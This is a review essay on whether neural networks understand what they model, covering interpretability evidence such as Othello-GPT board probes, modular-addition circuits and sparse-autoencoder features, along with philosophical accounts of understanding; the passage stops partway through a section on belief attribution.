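In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which start occupied. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore alter many squares, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

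In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in such lists. It was a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with eight layers and 512 numbers in each activation. Each token named one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The network started with random weights and no information about the rules, or even about which squares are next to each other.

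One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first version and 5.17% for the second, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. A network trained on the remaining games still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

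They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. A more flexible probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Training had evidently put information about the board into the activations, but the network might not have used it to choose moves.

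### Changing one disc

Li and colleagues took a position and chose one occupied square, such as E6 with a white disc on it. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black, then let the network finish its computation. Editing a single layer was not enough, because later layers also use unedited information about earlier moves. In one example, the disc returned to its original colour in the network's representation at the next layer, so they repeated the edit at each of the last five layers.

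They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If eight moves were legal, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted both the legal moves missing from that list and the illegal moves on it. A list with seven legal moves and one illegal move would count as two errors.

Across 1,000 positions, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the edited board. After the edit, the average was 0.12. Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 edited boards that no legal game could produce, on which the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is more impressive because the training data contained no such positions, so a network that had only learned which moves tend to follow which others would have had little basis for predicting the legal moves. The best explanation is that the later layers computed the legal moves from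 the board that the activations represented.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues made their edits by searching for activations that would satisfy a flexible probe. Such a search could find unusual activations that affect the network in unintended ways. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler method. They used a linear probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Its accuracy reached 99.6%, compared with 75% for black and white.

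The difference makes sense because the players alternate. A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is. A direction that represents "mine" goes with black on half the turns and with white on the other half, so a linear probe for black can make little use of it. The failure of the earlier linear probes showed only that researchers were looking for the wrong property. Since the rules are the same for both players, a network can predict legal moves without representing which colour is which.

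With these directions, an edit takes a single addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αv,

where x is the activation, v is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the strength of the edit. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Removing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. So the simple method worked at least as well as the search.

Nanda and colleagues also traced part of the circuit that produces the board. A square outside the centre is empty unless a player has already moved there. In the first layer, components called attention heads copy information about earlier moves to the current position. A probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before this step and 98.9% after it. They also found a direction for discs that had just changed colour. When they subtracted it for one such disc, the network's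 predictions mostly matched a board on which that disc had not flipped, and errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

However, the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct list of legal moves often appears at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules might be enough then, because fewer squares are empty and each one is more likely to be a legal move. Yet editing the board in late positions still worked, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network may have several circuits for the same task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that Othello networks use the board information only in certain layers and at certain stages of the game.

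The finding that such networks represent the board holds for more than one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. The researchers recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, without learning from labelled boards, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

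### From memorising to calculating

Editing the board showed that Othello-GPT uses it, but most of the steps the model takes to work out the board from the moves remained unexplained. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave a much more complete account of a simpler network. That network had one layer and learned addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with hours numbered from 0 to 112. On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

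There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This late jump is an example of grokking. To explain it, the researchers examined the network's weights and activations to find out how it was adding.

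They found that it turns the numbers into angles. For inputs a and b, and each possible answer c, it does roughly the following:

1. It converts a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how many times the angle goes round the circle as the input runs from 0 to 113.
2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of the total angle, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
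3. It gives each answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The correct answer therefore gets the highest score, and the network never has to subtract 113 when the total is too large.

The method is easy to check by hand on an ordinary clock, with twelve o'clock as 0. With k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. Take a = 5 and b = 9, which are at 150 and 270 degrees. Their cosines are −0.87 and 0, and their sines are 0.5 and −1. The identities give

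cos(total) = (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5

sin(total) = (0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87.

The numbers 0.5 and 0.87 are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the position of two o'clock. To score an answer c, we multiply 0.5 by the cosine of its angle, multiply 0.87 by the sine, and add the results. The answer 2 gets 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and the answer 8, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

Answers 1 and 3 also score 0.87, which is close to the correct answer's score. A second frequency helps separate them from the correct answer. With k = 5, each hour is 150 degrees, so neighbouring hours are far apart on the circle.

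| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

No wrong answer now has a total above 1. With 113 hours, neighbouring answers are even closer together on the circle, and the network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. The activations rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. Of the 512 neurons in the network's hidden layer, 433 mostly followed a single frequency. A weighted sum of the cosines in step 3 accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

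Interventions supported the same conclusion. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five improved them, reducing the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) by 70%. When the researchers replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with values from their formulas, the loss rose by only 3%. A vague description of the network could not have passed this test, because the formulas had to supply a number for each neuron and each pair of inputs.

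Once the researchers knew which frequencies mattered, they could look for them earlier in training. Up to about 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and hardly used these frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them increasingly, although its results on unseen pairs barely changed. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, the memorised answers faded and performance on unseen pairs jumped. The training procedure pushed weights towards zero, which favoured the trigonometric method because it needed smaller weights than memorising. Without this or some similar pressure, the networks' performance on unseen pairs never jumped.

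After 9,000 passes, the network added unfamiliar pairs badly, although the circuit for adding them was largely in place. Inspecting the network could therefore reveal an ability that was not yet visible in its behaviour. But the network was tiny and had one exact task, and the analysis took a lot of manual work. Nanda and colleagues expect larger models to have bigger and more numerous circuits, which would be much harder to work out this way.

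### Good directions from an impossible map

Networks trained on other data may be much less orderly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use an imaginary game to show why good predictions can hide this. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A program's rate of legal moves is therefore very weak evidence of whether it represents the board.

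Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides and trained transformers to predict each next turn. Some transformers learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and some from random walks through the city. On new trips, between 96% and 99% of the transformers' routes were valid. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

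The researchers then tested whether the networks kept track of places. Two drivers with the same destination who reach the same corner by different streets have the same choices from there, so a network with a correct map should allow the same continuations for both. It should also recognise continuations that are possible from one place but not from another.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the current intersection | Same place, same continuations | Recognises continuations that separate two places |
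|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest in simulated traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The probe results look excellent, but two of the networks failed both new tests badly. The test for the same place is strict, since a network fails a comparison if even one of 30 sampled continuations is acceptable after one route but not the other. A score of 10% therefore means that the network rarely treated two routes to the same corner as fully equivalent, not that 90% of its turns were wrong.

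Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their procedure used the real intersections and added a false street only when a route made no sense without one. The map for the random-walk network contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Occasional slips could not explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes with errors added at the network's error rate was much closer to Manhattan. The drawing does not show that the network stores such a map, since the network's directions need not correspond to any fixed map.

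The weakness mattered when the networks had to handle detours. The researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. For the network trained on shortest routes, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66% with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, and to 6% with a 10% chance. The random-walk network did much better, producing valid routes on 97% of trips even when random legal turns replaced about half of its choices. Its training data included many more strange situations, which may be why it learned more about the streets.

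The same tests gave a better result for one of Li and colleagues' networks. The Othello-GPT trained on random games allowed the same continuations for the same board in 98% of cases, and it kept playing legally when the researchers changed its moves. The version trained on championship games scored 0% on the first test and failed the second when even a few moves were changed. Both networks had scored well on legal moves, and flexible probes had recovered the board from both. The network that passed is also the one that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg edited, so two quite different methods support the claim that it tracks the board.

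The taxi study tested large language models with puzzles about which of three people sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same possibilities open, it judged further clues consistently in only 21% of cases. GPT-4 is an old model, and the result may not hold for its successors. It still shows that a model can solve a puzzle without reliably tracking which possibilities remain.

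### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

It is possible to predict well without a deeper explanation. Johannes Kepler, for example, could predict where a planet would be by describing its orbit as an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also explains falling objects and tides. The force between two bodies is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's explanation.

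They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. A network that already represented Newton's quantities should need only a few examples to learn this. For our own solar system, they gave the network 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly.

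In a larger version, they searched for the formula that best described the network's force predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

This comparison was not entirely fair. The size of the force depends on the planet's mass, which the network could not have worked out from the positions because a planet's mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun. Other parts of the study avoid this problem. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces on each planet so that its mass didn't matter. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths do reflect both masses. The formula they recovered there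 was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong, although it does make the force weaker at greater distances.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the 2025 network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so the network began training with no information that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501. It never fully learned this. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read positions from the network's tokens, the R² was only 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit looked blurred. A network that represents distances this poorly can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

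They made three changes. They gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise to the positions during training so that it would learn to tolerate small errors, and limited how far back it could look. Newton's law needs only the recent past. If Δt is a short time step and r is now the planet's position relative to the sun, then approximately

r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (Δt)² GM r(t)/|r(t)|³,

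where M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's current motion, and the last one bends its path towards the sun. Fitting an ellipse, by contrast, takes more of the orbit.

With the first two changes and a long history, the transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. With a short history, it developed representations of Newton's force. Liu and colleagues chose the short history because they knew the law, which arguably supplied part of the answer, but the restriction contains no information about gravity or how force changes with distance. The 2025 result therefore shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a Newtonian model, not that transformers can't learn one.

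### One board or many rules?

The orbit study also returned to Othello, with newly trained networks and a different test. The researchers assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board position and trained the networks briefly on 100 labelled lists of moves. A network that relies on the board when it learns something new should give the same label to different lists that lead to the same position. Othello training did not improve the transformer's score on this measure, which was 0.70 with that training and 0.71 without it, where 1 is perfect.

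Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks tracked only as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move. When the researchers trained networks to report the whole board, the reported board was often wrong but still had the same legal moves as the real one. Two positions with different discs can allow the same next moves, so training a network to predict only the next move puts less pressure on it to distinguish them.

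Vafa and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis by the LessWrong contributor jylin04 and others as support for their view that such networks lack a coherent world model. The analysis concluded that an Othello network had learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning local rules that each work in some situations. For example, one rule might be that if the opponent has just played on one square and a neighbouring square is full, a third square has changed colour. The lack of a coherent world model doesn't follow from the number of rules alone, since many local rules could together produce a correct board, which later layers could then use. It would follow if the rules contradicted one another or failed in positions where the board was needed.

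The Othello experiments therefore support the claim that at least one network uses a structured representation of the board to predict legal moves, including in positions that could not have appeared in its training data. The network probably has other ways to make the same predictions late in the game, and networks of this kind may not rely on a board representation when they learn a different task. Freeborn expects competence in neural networks to be spread over locally reliable fragments like these, and calls the result "fractured understanding". Whether it counts as understanding depends on which philosophical account one accepts.

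### When several explanations fit one network

Even a successful intervention may not show which algorithm a network is running. Researchers often describe their aim as *causal abstraction*. They propose an algorithm, match each of its variables to part of the network's activations, and check that changing an activation has the same effect as changing the matching variable. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's edits have this form, with the squares of the board as variables. The match is a mathematical function called an alignment map, which defines how to read each variable from the activations and how to write a new value into them.

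If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, the test becomes too easy to pass. Imagine a network that adds hours on a 12-hour clock. Its first layer only copies the two inputs, and a later layer adds them. A researcher wrongly believes that the first layer contains the sum. For the inputs 9 and 5, her map reads the copied numbers, adds them and gives 2. To change the sum to 6, the map keeps the 9 and replaces the 5 with another 9, since 9 + 9 is 6 on the clock. The later layer then adds 9 and 9 and returns 6, as she predicted. Her test succeeds every time, but only because her map does the addition she attributes to the first layer.

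Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently powerful map can match any neural network to any algorithm, so causal abstraction without limits on the map is uninformative. Most researchers avoid this problem by using linear maps, which could not make the total start again at twelve in the clock example. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, and a network might store some information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this restriction, there is no principled way to balance the map's complexity against how well it fits.

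Interventions have not removed this problem, which also arose in the previous section's dispute over powerful probes. The simpler Othello result is more valuable because adding one fixed direction to an activation leaves little room for the researcher's own method to work out the legal moves.

Different networks can also solve the same problem in different ways. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that some transformers do modular addition with the clock method and others with a different method, which they named "Pizza". *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) adds that a single network can contain several such algorithms in parallel.

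*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) asks whether mechanistic interpretability is "identifiable", which means whether the evidence can single out one explanation of a network. It might not if, for example, a network has two copies of the same adding circuit and either is enough to produce the right answer. One researcher keeps only the first copy and finds that the network still adds correctly. Another does the same with the second copy. Each could reasonably report their circuit as the explanation, because it accounts for all the network's answers. If they remove one copy at a time, neither seems to matter. The network stops adding only when they remove both, and they would have to think of trying that combination out of about 10³⁰ possible ones in a network with just 100 components.

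## Which philosophical accounts can evidence about a model's internals satisfy?

Whether a network understands anything depends partly on what understanding requires, so even a complete description of one of its circuits doesn't settle the question. Two works connect the experiments to a theory of understanding in unusual detail. Beckmann and Queloz start from an idea that many philosophers share and look for mechanisms in language models that fit it. Freeborn proposes a new definition that could apply to machines as well as people and checks several small networks against it.

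### Three kinds of connection

Beckmann and Queloz hold that understanding something means seeing how its parts connect. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects, and pair each kind with a mechanism researchers have found inside neural networks.

| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | A feature | Descriptions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge |
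| State-of-the-world | Different things that are related in fact | Links between features, or an internal state that the network updates | The bridge and San Francisco |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A circuit | All the sums on a clock with 113 hours |

They treat these as a hierarchy in which a model needs features before it can link them into facts, and has principled understanding only when a rule replaces separately stored facts.

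### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A text can name the Golden Gate Bridge, call it San Francisco's most famous landmark, or describe it in another language. A model predicts the next words better if it treats all of these as references to the same thing, so training favors a shared internal representation.

Templeton and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder* to find a candidate for one in Claude 3 Sonnet. Many researchers think language models store more features than there are numbers in an activation, by letting the features' directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very long list. Researchers then name a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. One of the millions of directions in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, and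 seemed to stand for transit infrastructure.

The researchers tested the bridge feature in three ways:

- **Sensitivity.** The feature became active for various descriptions of the bridge, in different languages, and for photographs of it.
- **Specificity.** It reached its strongest activations only when the input involved this bridge. Other bridges and other San Francisco landmarks activated it weakly at most, so it was not a general feature for bridges or famous sights.
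- **Steering.** When the researchers turned the feature up so far that the model claimed to be the bridge, it also steered conversations on other subjects back to the bridge.

A sceptic could accept the first two results and still deny that the feature stands for the bridge, because any system that predicts text well will have internal variables that correlate with what the text is about. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the steering result shows the feature also influences what the model writes. They add an argument from the philosophers Mollo and Millière that training gives internal states functions by keeping those that improve prediction, much as natural selection keeps useful traits. A state kept because it helps predict text about the bridge therefore has the function of indicating the bridge, and it is in error when it becomes active for something else.

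Since steering used an extreme setting, a better test of the feature's ordinary role would be to suppress it and check whether the model can no longer discuss the bridge normally but can still discuss other landmarks.

Beckmann and Queloz mention that some features found by sparse autoencoders fail on new data or reflect statistical artefacts. Another difficulty is *feature splitting*, where the researchers' choice of settings determines whether they find a few broad features or many narrow ones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that this is always a defect. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the correct way to divide up an animal, and interpretability researchers could likewise choose the division that best serves their purpose.

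That advice is sensible for someone who wants to predict or control a model, but the case for conceptual understanding depends on a single representation that unifies the bridge's many appearances. If a different setting produced one feature for photographs of the bridge and another for written descriptions, researchers would have to show that the model connects the two elsewhere.

### From facts to rules

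Having a concept of the bridge is different from knowing where it is. Beckmann and Queloz describe how a model could store such facts in its weights. When the bridge feature is active, the weights in a later step activate other features, such as "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937". Interventions suggest that models add much of this information in layers called multilayer perceptrons, which process each token's activation separately. These links stay the same after training, but some facts depend on the date, and in 1900 the bridge did not exist. A feature for that year might suppress the usual link, but Beckmann and Queloz know of no test of this.

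Beckmann and Queloz's example of a model that keeps up with changing facts is Othello-GPT, which updates its representation of the board after each move. A reviewer objected that a classifier could pick out jet streams, which are bands of fast, high-altitude wind, from the numbers in a climate simulation, yet few people would say that the simulation understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a simple linear probe can read Othello-GPT's representation of the board, that editing this representation changes the model's moves, and that the directions for neighbouring squares seem to lie close together, as the squares do. They are careful about the last point because Li and colleagues had seen a weaker version of the pattern in a control with random data.

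These replies may not separate the two cases. A climate simulation stores wind speeds on a grid whose points correspond to places on the earth, and changing the stored high-altitude winds would change the storms it predicts. So the simulation seems to pass similar tests. Either it also has some understanding of the weather, or Othello-GPT's understanding must involve something more than a readable internal model that affects its output.

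Principled understanding requires a circuit that applies a general rule. A circuit called an *induction head* helps a model repeat patterns. If "Michael Jordan" appears in a text and "Michael" appears again later, one component has already marked "Jordan" as the token that came after "Michael". A second component finds the mark and makes "Jordan" more likely. This works even for random tokens, so the circuit doesn't depend on memorised names. Beckmann and Queloz consider the induction head only a step towards principled understanding, because it copies text and doesn't connect facts. Their main example of principled understanding is the modular-addition network, which stopped relying on memorised sums and began to calculate them with angles.

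They call this network's understanding *crystallised* because its circuit is fixed once training ends. *Fluid* understanding would be the ability to work out an unfamiliar rule on the spot, such as how one coloured grid is changed into another, given a few example pairs. They report that language models did worse than people on such puzzles, though most of their evidence dates from 2025 or earlier. They regard this as a limit on the kind of understanding models have, and don't think it shows that models have none.

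### Several mechanisms for one answer

The modular-addition network was trained on a single task, and its training strongly favored an efficient solution. A large language model's training favors a single method less strongly, and the model often uses several at once. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59 by combining one mechanism that estimated the sum at roughly 92 with others that computed its final digits, and only 95 fits all the results. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the same model used one pathway that raised the probability of sports in general and another that linked Jordan to basketball.

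The quality of the mechanisms also varies. Merullo and colleagues measured how much small changes to a model's weights affected its errors across many inputs. When they removed the weights that mattered for only a few inputs, the model became much worse at reciting texts and answering factual questions from memory, but it could still mostly reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. This suggests that some of the model's memorised material was stored separately from its more general methods.

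A worse mechanism can also override a better one. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the argument's content can override it. Finding such a circuit would therefore show that the model has a way to judge validity, but not that the model used the circuit for a particular answer. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models have real forms of understanding but don't yet deserve the trust we give to a person who relies on a few well-tested principles.

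### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn defines what he calls *systematic understanding*. A system has it, for some property of a target, to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable links, which Freeborn calls *bridge principles*, connect parts of the model to parts of the target.
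4. The system can use the model to work out facts about the property, at least approximately.

In the modular-addition network, the property is which answer is correct for each pair of numbers. The bridge principles include the convention that a certain token stands for 55 and the rule that the network's answer is the one with the highest score. Without these principles, the network would only be turning some numbers into others. The fourth condition rules out cases where only an outsider can extract the information. If a researcher's probe recovers a board position that the network never uses, that success is the researcher's and doesn't satisfy the condition.

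Freeborn suggests two ways to check for memorising. One is to change details that shouldn't matter, such as the grass behind a cow, and see whether the answer stays the same. The other is to ask whether the system has found a description of the data shorter than a list of every item.

The second check is hard to apply. A table of all 12,769 sums would take about 87,000 bits, since each of the 113 possible answers needs just under seven. Judging by the layer sizes Freeborn reports, his version of the network has more than 400,000 weights, so even at one bit per weight it would be longer than the table. Looking only at the answers doesn't help either, because a complete table gives the same ones. The check therefore has to require a short description of how the network produces its answers.

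Such a description seems to exist for this network, since simple formulas could replace most of the neurons in its hidden layer. Freeborn found that the scores in his version depended mainly on a small set of frequencies. Nobody has a comparably short description of a large language model, but failure to find one could just mean that researchers haven't looked in the right way.

Freeborn also trained two networks on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The first learned curves that gave the planet's position in the sky at each date. The second fitted the size, shape and timing of an elliptical orbit and calculated the positions from that. Its orbit had a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (departure from a circle) of 0.096, compared with modern values of about 687 days and 0.093. Both networks captured real regularities, but only the second had a model of the orbit. Freeborn had built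 the ellipse into that network, though, and says it is debatable how much of the understanding belongs to the network.

### Why understanding might come in fragments

All of Freeborn's examples involve small, well-defined tasks. He expects networks in general to have real but *fractured* understanding, for three reasons. A large network can fit its training data just as well with a patchwork of local rules as with one general rule. Training improves the network in small steps, so it may reach a patchwork first. Once the patchwork predicts well enough, training does little to replace it. The modular-addition network did replace its memorised sums, but only because the task had a simple rule and the training procedure penalised large weights.

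He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis to separate a patchwork from a unified theory, in which evidence for one part also supports the others. While the network was still memorising, its correct answer to 3 + 4 gave no reason to trust its answer to 50 + 70. Once it used one method for both, a correct answer to either was evidence that the other was correct too.

As an example from language models, Freeborn cites Nikankin and colleagues, who found that models do arithmetic with many partial rules rather than memorised answers or a fully general method. He also says that models fail more often as the numbers get larger, but he cites a 2019 study, which is a poor guide to current models.

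Both accounts are deliberately limited in scope. Beckmann and Queloz confine their conclusion to the kinds of understanding that consist in seeing connections. Freeborn sets aside the psychological side of understanding, as well as causal understanding, which would require a model to predict the effects of interventions on the target. He also doesn't judge large language models as a whole. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) offers a similar definition, in which a system understands a domain if and only if it has a "structure-sensitive mental model" that helps it predict and compress data there. On this view, explaining is a separate, social act in which one tries to pass one's model on to someone else.

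### Does the modular-addition network understand addition?

Researchers know more about how the modular-addition network works than about almost any other network, so it is a good test case. The table shows the verdict for this network under each of five accounts, and what would change for a large language model.

| Account | Does the network understand? | Why | For a large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
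| Khalifa | No | It calculates the answer but doesn't know that anything explains it | It can state correct explanations, but may not know them |
| Hills | No | It has at most two of her six abilities | It can attempt all six, and ordinary questions can test them |
| De Regt | Very little | It uses no theory to explain its answers | It can answer questions that require a theory, so its understanding is a matter of degree |
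| Kvanvig | Possibly | One correct method connects all the sums, but using a method may not be the same as grasping it | It has far more information, but the parts may fit together less well |
| Freeborn | Yes | It meets all four conditions for this one property | Yes for some properties, each of which needs its own evidence |

These verdicts are less favourable than those of Beckmann and Queloz, who write that the circuit "functionally satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding". They credit it with explanatory connections like those Khalifa describes, the truth that Kvanvig requires, and the inferential ability that Hills emphasises.

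The network receives two numbers and returns a score for each possible answer. Of the abilities on Hills's list, it can perhaps draw a conclusion from the reasons for it, and do the same in a similar case. But it can't follow an explanation, give one, or put one into its own words. Someone who accepts *Why We Care About Understanding* could reply that these are tests of communication. That may be a good reason to reject Hills's account, but it doesn't show that the network satisfies the account.

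Khalifa's account raises a different problem. On a 113-hour clock, 55 + 71 is 13 because the total, 126, is one full turn plus 13. The network carries out a matching rotation, but nothing in it seems to represent the rotation as the reason for the answer. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that the network has something like justification, because it uses its method consistently and training favoured simplicity. But the researchers chose the penalty that favoured simplicity. If training compared two methods and kept the better one, the comparison belongs to the network and its training together, not to the finished network.

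De Regt's account is easier for machines to satisfy in some ways. According to the podcast Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, his kind of understanding requires neither subjective awareness nor truth. But it does require explanations. In terms of the test Barman and colleagues propose, the network can answer what-questions about sums and can show how an answer changes when 71 becomes 72. Nobody can ask it why, or what would happen on a clock with 100 hours, because its input format doesn't allow such questions. Barman and colleagues would grant it a minimal form of understanding.

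Researchers can describe almost exactly how the small network works, but it has few abilities. Large language models have many, and their internal workings are mostly unknown. This makes Hills's and De Regt's accounts, which depend on abilities, easier to satisfy and test. Kvanvig's and Freeborn's accounts become harder to judge because they depend on how the model organises its information.

Friedman and Duede note that language models often give misleading explanations of how they reached an answer. This needn't disqualify the models from understanding on Hills's account, which requires an explanation of the fact, not of how one reached it. A person can explain why 36 + 59 is 95 without knowing what her brain did when she added the numbers.

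### Getting from a mechanism to understanding

People who agree on all these findings may still need an extra premise to conclude from them that a model understands. At least four such premises appear in this debate.

One is that passing the test *constitutes* understanding. On Freeborn's definition, a network that meets his conditions has systematic understanding without further argument. The drawback is that the definition covers very simple systems. Nothing in it seems to exclude the EQUATION program, or a pocket calculator, which doesn't memorise sums and has fixed links between its keys and numbers. Freeborn may not mind, since he treats understanding as a matter of degree and doesn't claim to analyse the everyday word. But a reader who has in mind the abilities Hills describes will take the claim that a network understands addition to mean much more than Freeborn has shown.

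People can also argue that understanding is the *best explanation* of a result. Freeborn observes that the uneven performance of current models leads some people to ask how a model could do so well without understanding, and others to ask how it could make such mistakes if it had any. Both groups are comparing explanations, so the strength of their argument depends on the alternatives. For the modular-addition network, the method with angles already explains the answers, and saying that the network understands predicts nothing further. For a language model, the claim does predict success on unfamiliar problems that need the same principle, and the main alternative explanation is that the model uses a collection of partial rules.

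*Why We Care About Understanding* recommends looking at errors, because the mistakes of a system that understands should follow a pattern that reflects the limits of its model. This can help distinguish understanding from guessing, but it is less useful for distinguishing understanding from partial rules, which also produce patterned errors. For example, if the mechanism that estimates a sum's size were wrong while the one that computes the last digit worked, the model might answer 85 or 105 instead of 95.

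A third assumption is that machines *resemble people* in the relevant way. Anyone who tests a model with an exam written for people assumes that it will make human mistakes. Beckmann and Queloz's own findings about parallel mechanisms are evidence against a similar assumption about internals, that one good mechanism plays the part it would in a person. They concede that people also rely on shortcuts, but think people are distinctive in being able to override them and look for simpler principles. The contrast may be less sharp than they suggest. In the study of logical validity, plausibility influenced models less when they reasoned step by step, which looks like at least a partial ability to override a shortcut. It seems safer to check the resemblance separately for each ability.

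The last assumption is that the same *functional role* is enough. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it does, whatever it is made of. Yetman points out that, given some form of functionalism, a system that replicates cognitive processes actually has them. Beckmann and Queloz seem to assume something similar when they say that the addition circuit "functionally" satisfies philosophers' conditions.

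Functionalism would still leave open whether a model's feature plays the same role as a person's concept. The bridge feature responds to words and pictures and affects what the model writes. A San Franciscan's concept of the bridge does this too, but it also helps her drive there, notice that a lane has closed, and decide whether to take the ferry. Functionalism alone doesn't say how much of this role a model must share. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly makes the related objection that a system can represent spatial relations without thereby understanding space. Yetman stays neutral on whether representations give a model understanding. Anyone who thinks understanding also needs a certain history or experience will reject functionalism about understanding altogether.

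### Is the internal evidence too fragile?

Friedman and Duede criticise a method for looking for beliefs, desires and intentions in language models. Researchers list what a state must do to count as, for example, a belief, then look for an internal state that does it. On one such list, beliefs should be mostly accurate, fit together, occur across many subjects, and guide what the system does.

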